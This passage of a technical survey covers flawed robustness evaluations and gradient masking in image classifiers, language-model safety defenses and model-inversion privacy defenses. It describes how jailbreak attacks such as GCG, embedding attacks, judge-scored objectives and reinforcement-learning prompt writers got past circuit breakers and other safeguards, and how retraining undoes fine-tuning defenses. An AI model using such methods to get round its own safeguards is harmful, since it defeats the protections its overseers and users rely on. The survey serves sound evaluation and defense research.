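*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warned in 2020 against relying on automated tests. AutoAttack's designers had tested four of the thirteen defenses the paper examined, and AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that hand-designed attacks broke completely. Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a more striking case because its AutoAttack score would have put it at or near the top of the public ranking.

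### The attack that broke its own rules

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, had reported accuracy near zero. Its attack ran up to 20 rounds of PGD. The code limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 within each round, but every new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could grow by up to 8/255 per round.

Fort found the error when a separately written version of the attack gave different results. Fort then ran the original code and measured perturbations of 15.8/255 after the second round, 23.6/255 after the third and 30.5/255 after the fourth. By round 20, the noise could obscure the image. Zhang and colleagues put the excess at ten times the bound, while Fort put it at twenty. Both figures can be right, because the code allowed perturbations of up to twenty times the bound and an example image in Fort's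 note had reached 83/255.

Jie Zhang confirmed the bug by email on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Fort published a note in January 2025, and the revised figures followed in February. Comparing each finished image with the original would have revealed the problem immediately, and this check is as important for people who break defenses as for people who build them.

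The correction raised the defense's accuracy from near zero to about 11% and 14%. Fort maintains that the defense has meaningful robustness and reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that respect the bound. That test used a stronger model, with classifiers on all 54 layers used in the original paper, whereas Zhang and colleagues had attacked a version based on a public demonstration notebook. Both results may therefore be accurate. But if Fort's figure is only slightly above 20%, it is less than half the original 48.16%, and a better attack could lower it further.

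Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the defense. In a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the model labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people agreed with the model. If changes of 8/255 can alter what people see, some of these images are not adversarial examples. But two images are very little evidence, the short list may have steered the answers, and Fort doesn't say how people labelled the unaltered pictures. Such an effect would also lower other models' scores on the same images, so it could not restore the defense's place in the ranking.

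### From interpretable gradients to robustness

The recognizable pictures had seemed like independent evidence of robustness, because earlier research had found them in robust networks. Changing an image to raise a class's logit on an adversarially trained network tends to make the image resemble that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing and suggested that all robust classifiers might have this property.

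Fort and Lakshminarayanan relied on the converse of the earlier finding. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. This does not follow from the earlier finding, because even if all robust networks have interpretable gradients, fragile networks could have them too.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" itself contains evidence against the hypothesis. It reports an attack on seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, which built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions while adding noise and random shifts. The results were again recognizable pictures, such as a geyser behind trees, although ordinary classifiers have practically no robustness. The defense puts the same ingredients (several resolutions, noise and shifts) inside the model, so any attack through the model also uses them.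 These ingredients may be enough to explain why the perturbations look natural.

A theoretical result also supports this. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that a network's gradient lies mostly along the data manifold, the surface of natural images, exactly when small random noise that leaves the surface affects the output much less than noise in general. This condition depends on the ratio between the two effects. Suppose one network's output has slope 1 along the surface and 0.1 away from it, and another's has slopes 100 and 10. Their gradients point in the same direction and look equally natural, but the second network's output changes a hundred times as fast. The condition also concerns tiny random noise, whereas robustness depends on the worst change of size ε.

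In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) give the best evidence for the converse. They trained networks on clean images only, with an added loss term that favours gradients that point in meaningful directions. The directions came either from simple rules, such as pointing towards another image of the desired class, or from a diffusion model. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

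| Training | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients aligned by simple rules | 7.5 to 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 24.0 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial training | 37.6 | 24.6 |

Ganz and colleagues concluded that the link between aligned gradients and robustness runs both ways. Their results show that training for aligned gradients can bring some robustness, but the amount ranges from almost nothing to nearly as much as adversarial training provides. Natural-looking gradients therefore aren't enough to tell how robust a network is.

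An earlier defense, ME-Net, had already shown how misleading they can be. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) randomly deleted pixels from an image and filled the gaps by matrix estimation, which assumes that the image has a simple overall structure. The paper reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 40.8% without adversarial training and 52.8% with it, under 1,000 steps of PGD with BPDA. This attack did not average over the random deletions.

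*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested a variant with a faster method of filling the gaps. Averaging over the deletions lowered accuracy from 35% to 15% without adversarial training and from 50% to 32% with it, which is below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. The paper also found that, without the deletions, the underlying classifier had highly interpretable gradients but only about 10% accuracy under attack. This is higher than an ordinary network's accuracy, so the gradients did reflect some robustness, but far less than the original evaluation had claimed.

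The same paper nevertheless counted interpretability in favour of another defense, a set of adversarially trained detectors. Interpretability was one of several reasons to think that the attack had found most of the detectors' weaknesses. The detectors were also simple, with no component likely to mask gradients, and giving the attack more steps and restarts lowered their accuracy by only one more percentage point.

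## Language models and defenses of private data

Researchers also use gradients to search for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers, and to test whether a model reveals its training data. In both fields, they have sometimes taken a failed search as evidence of safety or privacy. As with image classifiers, the defense may only have disrupted the search, or the search may have been weak.

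### How circuit breakers work

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense that acts on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The defense is meant to interrupt a harmful answer even after the model has begun to write it.

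The training uses one set of harmful responses and another of ordinary conversations and refusals. If r(x) is the original model's representation of a text x and r′(x) is that of the model in training, the two losses are

rerouting loss (harmful text) = max( 0, cos( r(x), r′(x) ) )

retain loss (other text) = ‖ r(x) − r′(x) ‖

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss turns the representation of harmful text until it is at right angles to the original, and the second keeps all other representations where they were. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

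Zou and colleagues tested the defense on two small open models with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses gradients to search for text to add to the request.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
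|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

### The embedding attack as a check

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called its embedding. The attack in the last row uses the gradient to adjust these numbers directly, much as PGD adjusts pixels. The adjusted embeddings usually match no real text, so the attack poses no realistic threat to a closed model, whose users can only send text. Zou and colleagues call the attack's threat model unrealistically strong. Someone who has the weights could run the attack, but could also retrain the model.

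The embedding attack is still a useful check. Every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any embeddings can do at least as well as one limited to text of the same length. Against Mistral with circuit breakers, however, the embedding attack succeeded less often than PAIR. The comparison is rough because the two attacks differ in prompt length and in what they optimize, but it suggests that the embedding attack missed successful inputs it could have found.

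Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler re-tested the defense in 2024 and reported that the embedding attack succeeded 100% of the time after simple changes to the optimization. The attack can alter the embeddings by any amount, so its earlier failures pointed to a fault in the attack, as with the dimensionality detector.

There is some reason to suspect gradient masking. The original embedding attack worked well on the undefended models, so the defense must have made the search harder. Zou and colleagues also found that the representations often become much larger once the circuit breakers take effect, which could disturb the gradient.

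There is stronger evidence that the original test was weak. Schwinn and Geisler improved the optimization and did not need to replace a missing derivative, so the model's own gradient must have been usable. The original attack also did poorly on a version of Mistral that used adversarial training instead of circuit breakers. It succeeded 46.3% of the time, while one of the text attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time. Success rates alone can't show whether gradients were masked, but this seems to be at most the mild masking found with logit pairing, where a better search along the same gradient was enough.

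### Why gradients are only a rough guide to text

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. To compute a gradient, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) treats each token as if it could be partially replaced, and it uses the gradient to estimate how each possible swap would affect the loss. These estimates are often wrong because a real swap is a large change, so GCG uses them only to choose candidate swaps, which it then tests on the model.

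*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the gradient helps by choosing swaps at random instead. On Llama 3 without circuit breakers, random swaps did worse than gradient-based ones, so the gradient was somewhat informative. But random swaps combined with a better way of picking the best candidate easily beat ordinary GCG.

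A gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one is one of the usual signs of gradient masking in an image classifier. The sign is weaker for text, because the same result can occur on a model with no added defense.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call gradient-based attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. They bypassed 12 defenses of language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. Their reinforcement learning attack on circuit breakers had a 100% success rate. It trains a second language model to write better prompts, using scores from its earlier attempts, and needs no gradient from the defended model.

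Nasr and colleagues attribute the defenses' earlier good results to tests that used fixed lists of known prompts, or general-purpose attacks with little computing power, rather than to masking. They report both gradient-based and reinforcement-learning attacks for only one defense, which adds a protective prompt. The gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%, so that defense had evidently not made the gradient useless.

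### Aiming at the wrong target

GCG usually tries to make the model begin its response with a fixed phrase of agreement. Geisler and colleagues show a case where the attack raised the probability of such an opening above 60%, but the model then continued harmlessly. Targeting such an opening is especially unsuitable for testing circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt an answer that has already begun.

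Their own attack looks for a prompt x that maximizes the average harmfulness of the model's responses y:

max over x of E[ harmfulness(y) ]

The attack samples a few responses, and another language model, the judge, scores how harmful each one is. The attack then changes the prompt to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The new objective raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 35% to 73%, and on Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 2% to 23%, with the rest of the attack essentially unchanged. The success rate on the defended model reached 50% when the attack started from harmful responses that the undefended model had given. The 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, so it isn't comparable with the 23%.

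The old objective is therefore much of the reason for the 2% result, and a missing gradient cannot be the main cause. Circuit breakers still made this attack much harder, since 23% is less than a third of 73%. But Nasr and colleagues achieved 100%, so the remaining difference was not lasting protection.

The online post *breaking circuit breakers*, from July 2024, had already reported that changing the target phrase was enough to get past the defense in one case. One commenter objected that the testers had chosen and evaluated the phrase on the same single request. The testers replied that they had found a working phrase very easily, on the fourth try. Another reader argued that even a single case is informative, because a defense should be judged by its worst case. One success proves that the defense can fail, but a test on a single request is little evidence of how much work an attacker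 would usually need.

### Deciding what counts as success

An image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgment. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can also be attacked, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. A response may also look harmful without containing anything useful. A judge that counts such a response as a successful attack can make a model look less robust than it is, so measured robustness is no longer strictly an upper bound on true robustness.

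Fooling the judge is a particular risk for Geisler and colleagues, whose version of GCG optimized the score of the same judge that later decided whether the attack had succeeded. They checked randomly chosen responses and found no systematic problem. When they applied their objective to a version of PGD for text and used a different judge during the attack, the success rate on Llama 3 still rose from 57% to 69%. Fooling the judge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

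### Defenses against retraining

An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it on harmful examples. This attack uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which some defenses try to weaken. One such defense, Booster, simulates a single harmful training step and penalizes the model if that step makes harmful answers more likely. As in single-step adversarial training, the model may learn to resist one step but not many.

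Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six such defenses, including Booster, by training for longer. Their 72 runs covered four models and three learning rates. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

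The criterion that a model end more harmful than it was at release is easy to meet, since even a tiny increase counts. One defense kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability. Still, most of the defenses only delayed the attack.

Zloczower and colleagues suggest that some defenses may place the model on a nearly flat part of the loss, which longer training eventually escapes. That would resemble masking, but they say they have not established this mechanism for every method. The six defenses they studied also did not include RepNoise, which would have been a more direct test for masking. RepNoise tries to turn the model's representations of harmful text into noise so that the harmful gradient has no usable signal.

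*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attackers can also get around such safeguards without computing gradients, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. It recommends testing with both retraining and gradient-free attacks.

### Reconstructing private faces

In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct its private training data. Suppose a company has trained a classifier T to recognize certain people from private photographs. The attacker has the classifier's weights and an image generator G trained on other faces, and searches for the generator input z that minimizes

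L( T(G(z)), c )

where c is the person the attacker wants to see. If the search succeeds, G(z) is a face with that person's recognizable features. A better search might recover more, so measured leakage is normally a lower bound on true leakage.

Several defenses alter the gradients that this search uses:

- **NegLS** trains the classifier to be overconfident, which suppresses the gradient much as saturation does.
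- **RoLSS** removes a shortcut connection between late layers, through which gradients would otherwise pass easily.
- **Trap-MID** teaches the classifier to associate each person with a hidden pattern, so that the search finds the pattern instead of the face.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested these and other defenses with a standard attack and two adapted versions, which take larger steps and use different losses. With ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the chosen person's logit is p − 1, where p is that person's predicted probability, so it vanishes when p reaches 1. One of the new losses replaces the 1 with a target probability q slightly above 1, which keeps the derivative negative even when p reaches 1.

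The table gives the percentage of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognized as the right person, on two collections of celebrity photographs. The "adapted" columns show the best result among the three attacks.

| Classifier | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, adapted | CelebA, standard | CelebA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
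| RoLSS | 47.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |

NegLS had seemed to lower leakage on FaceScrub by 72 percentage points, but the adapted attacks shrank that reduction to 28 points. For Trap-MID, the reduction fell from 42 points to 10. NegLS's designers had tried larger steps and ordinary cross-entropy separately but not together, so they missed the weakness.

The undefended classifier also leaked more under the adapted attacks, so the standard attack was weak even without a defense, and masking is not the only cause of the increase. On CelebA, the adapted attacks barely affected NegLS, and its advantage over the undefended classifier grew from 12 points to 34. NegLS may really protect these data, or the adapted attacks may still be too weak. RoLSS leaked very little on CelebA, but it classified only 53.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 84.5%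 for the undefended classifier.

Looking at the gradients did not reveal which defenses were hiding leakage. NegLS's gradients visibly traced eyes, noses and mouths even though the standard attack mostly failed against it. Trap-MID's gradients looked much less like faces, yet its leakage rose to 87.3%. The pictures show the gradients at a normalized size, so they would not show that a gradient pointing the right way was very small.

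As with harmful text, the results depend on the judge. When Smith and colleagues replaced the separate classifier with an adversarially trained one, the share of faces recognized in the same images rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained target and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended target. They treat neither judge as the truth, but a third measure supports their finding about NegLS on FaceScrub. With the adapted attacks, the average distance between reconstructed and real faces, measured by a face-recognition network, fell from 1.217 to 0.796. The distance for the undefended classifier was 0.806 under the standard attack.

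Smith and colleagues also found that classifiers that are more robust to adversarial examples tend to leak more. A possible reason is that their gradients follow meaningful features of a face, which the generator can reproduce. Several defenses had seemed to be exceptions to this trade-off, but they fitted it better with a different attack and judge. The fit is still loose, and predictions of leakage from accuracy and robustness were typically off by about 16 percentage points for classifiers that Smith and colleagues had not used to fit the relationship.

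## Tests that reveal masking, and what they can miss

Designing an attack for a particular defense takes skill and time, and many evaluations skip this step. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker tests of whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack works badly. Most of these tests compare an attack's result with something the tester already knows, such as the result of a weaker attack.

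### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues (2018) list five signs of masking, which are results that a good attack should not produce. They add that these signs may not cover every case.

**A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** The point a single step reaches also lies within the perturbation bound, so a good iterative attack should find something at least as harmful. If FGSM fools a model on an image where PGD fails, PGD has missed an adversarial example, probably by stopping at a local maximum of the loss. This reasoning assumes that both attacks have the same goal and bound, which they did not in the tests of random resizing and padding. The sign also can't reveal masking that affects only single-step attacks. For example, after catastrophic overfitting, PGD does far better than FGSM, which is the expected order.

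**A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so should do at least as well. If a black-box attack succeeds on an image where a gradient-based attack failed, the gradient-based attack missed an adversarial example. A few such images are normal even without gradient masking, because the test compares two particular attacks with their own settings and computing budgets. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image and investigating the images where only the black-box attack succeeds.

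**An unbounded attack does not always succeed.** An attacker who may change an image by any amount can replace it with a picture of something else, so an adversarial example exists for all but odd models, such as one that gives every image the same label. An attack that fails has missed it. A bigger problem is that the test takes place far from the original image. An attack may get stuck there even though it searches the permitted region well, or it may succeed there but search the permitted region badly.

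**Random search can reveal masking.** If a gradient-based attack finds no adversarial examples but a search of 100,000 random points within the bound does, the attack is working badly. Random search is so inefficient that adversarial examples must be fairly common for it to find one. This reasoning fails for randomized defenses, which may make an ordinary mistake somewhere in 100,000 tries. A random search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because it can easily miss rarer examples.

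**A larger bound does not help the attack.** Every change permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the bound. If measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger bound has missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues also expect a much larger bound to make an attack much more successful. That is reasonable, but accuracy can also stay level because the classifier really is robust to the larger changes. For example, a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the threshold at 0.5, would ignore any change below 0.5 to a purely black-and-white image.

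Gomes ran most of these tests on the same set of CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracies in percent, at 8/255 unless stated otherwise. SPSA is a gradient-free attack, and the last two networks come from published variants of adversarial training.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no bound | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
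| PGD training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Clipped gradients | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

Adversarial Interpolation shows two warning signs. Doubling the bound barely lowers its accuracy, and the unbounded attack fails on 4% of images. Feature Scatter is harder to catch because its only warning sign is that the larger bound has little effect. The unbounded attack always succeeds against it, and SPSA does about as well as PGD. The network trained with clipped gradients shows none of the signs tested here, yet AutoAttack fools it on every image.

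### Estimating the gradient with SPSA

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned the comparison with black-box attacks into a practical test. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk (the average worst-case loss within the perturbation limit) minus the risk measured with that attack. The true risk is usually impossible to compute, but the increase in measured risk under a stronger attack is a lower bound on the obscurity.

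Their stronger attack was simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimization method from 1992 that needs only the model's outputs:

1. Draw a random pattern v that contains +1 or −1 for each pixel value.
2. Compute the loss at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small distance such as 0.01.
3. Estimate the gradient as ĝ = v · [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ.
4. Average the estimates from many patterns, take a step, and bring the image back inside the bound.

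For small δ, the fraction in step 3 is the slope of the loss along v, which equals Σⱼ gⱼvⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient at pixel value j. Multiplying this by vᵢ gives gᵢ plus a term gⱼvⱼvᵢ for every other pixel value. These extra terms are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero and leave gᵢ.

But the extra terms make each estimate very noisy. If the slopes at all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, the noise in one estimate is about 55 times as large as the slope. An attacker who averages the estimates from 256 patterns gets the sign of a given slope right about 61% of the time. With 8,192 patterns, the number Uesato and colleagues used, this rises to about 95%.

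SPSA can work despite masking because δ doesn't have to be tiny. Take the classifier that rounds its input down to the nearest tenth, and suppose its score rises with the rounded value. At an input of 0.55, with δ = 0.06, SPSA compares the scores at 0.61 and 0.49. These inputs round down to 0.6 and 0.4, so SPSA finds a positive slope. With δ = 0.01, both inputs round down to 0.5 and the estimate is zero. A small δ can still work on a whole image, because some of its thousands of pixel values usually lie close to a rounding boundary.

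Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack JPEG compression on ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 2/255. Accuracy was 15% under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA. For a version of PixelDefend at 8/255, accuracy was 75% under transferred FGSM and 10% under SPSA, although they could test only 100 images. On a PGD-trained network, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this evidence against masking "far from conclusive", but it is what one would hope to see if the network's gradients were not masked.

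Uesato and colleagues also found a defense whose weakness a transfer test had missed. It used a neural network to remove noise from images, and had won the 2017 competition. Its designers had computed their "white-box" attack on the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that attack, the defense kept 75% accuracy. The gradient through the denoiser and classifier together was usable, and PGD with that gradient reduced accuracy to 0%.

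### Checking a gradient against finite differences

The formula behind SPSA can also check whether a gradient is correct. The tester picks a direction v, measures the loss at a distance h on either side of the image, and compares

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h with ∇ₓL · v

If the backpropagated gradient disagrees with a finite-difference estimate at a very small step size h where the loss is smooth, the gradient code is probably wrong. This check would have revealed the BPDA wrapper in Sabre's first evaluation. With the random values fixed, it could also have revealed the missing gradient paths in attacks on the diffusion purifier GDMP.

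If the computed gradient and the measured slope agree at a very small h but not when h is close to ε, the gradient is correct but of little use to the attacker. In the earlier example based on Sabre's rounding function, the slope at 0.63 is −0.1, and a measurement with h = 0.001 gives the same value. With h = 0.03, the measured slope is about +1.7, because the function jumps between 0.60 and 0.66.

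A network can mask its gradients even when the two slopes agree. On a distilled network, for example, the probabilities may round to 0 and 1 at both points, which makes both slopes zero. The tester should also try many directions. Several values of h should be tried too, because subtracting two nearly equal losses can leave mostly rounding error.

### Plotting and measuring the loss surface

To plot a loss surface, a tester computes the loss at many points along one or two directions from an image. Gomes measured the loss along the gradient from a number of CIFAR-10 images and averaged the curves. The loss rose quickly and stayed high on an undefended network, and rose much less on a soundly defended one. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a single large step landed beyond the peak. Such plots help explain why an attack fails, but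 they leave out thousands of other directions.

Gomes also tried to express the degree of masking as a number. Among the measures were:

- the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which Tramèr and colleagues had already used;
- the average cosine similarity between the perturbations after consecutive PGD steps;
- the error of a linear prediction of the logit at a perturbed image;
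- the average size of the gradient.

Gomes preferred the two cosine measures. The cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD was 0.72 for the PGD-trained network, 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.12 for the network with clipped gradients and 0.07 for one that had undergone catastrophic overfitting. But it was also only 0.06 for the ordinary ResNet-18, on which PGD works perfectly, so the measure seems to capture how curved the loss is. Strong curvature is suspicious only in a network that otherwise looks robust.

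The way Gomes chose the measures has the same weakness. Gomes preferred those that correlated best with the gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks, but the ordinary ResNet-18 has a gap of 43 points. Gomes also treats a large gradient as a sign of masking, so the test would miss a saturated network, whose gradients are tiny. As Gomes notes, the values depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a network of the same type that is known to be sound for comparison.

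### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues gathered many of these tests into a checklist for evaluations. It includes versions of the five warning signs and several other checks on the attack itself:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not converged.
- Try an attack that uses only the predicted label. It is slow, but a defense is less likely to disrupt it by accident.
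- Fix the random values of a randomized defense. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly.
- Remove the protective parts of the defense and make sure that the attack then succeeds.
- Try any new attack on models that are known to be weak or that someone has deliberately made weak.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes the items on its checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. A worthless defense could probably pass every item, and PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses at the time, did not meet them all.

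Pintor and colleagues write that researchers mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply, and point to 13 later defenses whose evaluations again overstated robustness.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues tried to automate part of the work. Their program watches a gradient-based attack as it runs and looks for six kinds of failure:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
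|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | Averaging over random draws or nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image | Keeping the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
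| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | A closer stand-in or a different loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no bound | A different loss |

The second indicator is the average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀| over 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image, where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ is the loss at the i-th point.

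Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defenses with flawed evaluations, including defensive distillation and a JPEG defense. Each evaluation triggered at least one indicator. After the suggested repairs, accuracy fell to at most 9%, from a range of 32% to 95%. Evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered no indicators. This is a good result, but the researchers had picked defenses whose flaws they already knew about, and two sound evaluations are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms.

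Another experiment suggests that false alarms may be common. An unbounded attack failed on at least two of ten images for each of six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Gomes tested a network from one of the same papers, trained with extra unlabelled images. Unbounded PGD succeeded on every image, and accuracy at a bound of 8/255 was 59% under PGD and 57% under AutoAttack. For this defense at least, the earlier attack probably failed because of how it behaved far from the image, not because of masking within the bound.

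### A unit test for attacks

Programmers use unit tests to check a piece of code on a problem whose answer they know. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, applied the idea to attacks by altering the defended model so that an adversarial example must exist. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation bound and others exactly at its edge.
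2. Run all of these through the defended network, but stop before its last layer and record the output.
3. Train a new last layer to label the inner points and the original image "0" and the edge points "1". If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network. Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy.

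Most of the network stays the same, so whatever disrupted the attack should still be there. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The tester starts with the hardest version of the test and makes it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that level on any version, or if random points do nearly as well on the version where it does.

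A defense that detects adversarial examples needs two versions of the test. In one, the attack has to find an edge point that the detector accepts, and in the other, it has to find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses whose original evaluations were too weak, and it flagged 11 of them. Nobody had published a successful attack on two of the 11. One was a defense by Sarkar and co-authors, whose original attack found the planted adversarial examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's settings change during the attack. With these settings frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test and lowered the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other was a detector whose evaluation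 had used an attack that didn't take it into account. A new attack reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations for different reasons. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the model already misclassified, the attack could correct the mistake. The test can't detect this error because the altered network makes no mistakes on unperturbed images. In the other, the evaluation of Feature Scatter, the planted examples were so easy to find that random points succeeded more than 75% of the time.

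Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defenses they targeted. A failed test therefore suggests that a stronger attack may exist, but it doesn't measure how much robustness remains. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the experiment can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a failed unit test is a reason to distrust a claim of robustness before anyone has broken the defense. This would shift some of the work from attackers to the people claiming robustness.

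### Replacing the gradient with noise

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, used several of these tests on defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defense used a neural compression model called Hyperprior. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 79.2% without an attack and 77.8% after 400 steps of PGD with a bound of 16/255. When the researchers replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector, accuracy was 76.6%, so the real gradient helped the attack no more than noise did.

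This result alone doesn't prove masking, since a perfectly robust model would also have no direction that helps an attacker. Attacks that avoided Hyperprior's gradient showed that the cause was gradient masking. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of Hyperprior and CRDR, a compression model that can fill in realistic detail. Each attack took ten steps with a bound of 4/255.

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
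|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 61.7 |
| PGD through the whole system | 78.8 | 35.9 |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.8 | 59.8 |
| BPDA with the identity | 10.9 | 56.4 |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compression | 1.0 | 47.6 |

An attack with full access should be the strongest. It was the strongest of the four against CRDR but the weakest against Hyperprior. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction makes a defense robust and that masking doesn't explain the difference.

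Their evidence supports a weaker claim. When they ran the attack for 400 steps instead of ten, CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.1% to 19.2%, so their main results considerably overstate its robustness. Its low-realism version fell to 7.7%, so realism still seemed to help, but part of the gap exists because that version also classifies far fewer clean images correctly.

They also argue that robustness at a small bound is more likely to be real if the attack succeeds at a large one. Feature Scatter is a counterexample, because unbounded PGD always fools it while PGD at 8/255 misses many adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. Their plots of the loss surface are also inconclusive. The surfaces were about equally uneven at low and high realism, and about six times as uneven as the surface for the classifier alone, which could mean that both versions mask the gradient to some extent.

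### Kernel machines and high-frequency waves

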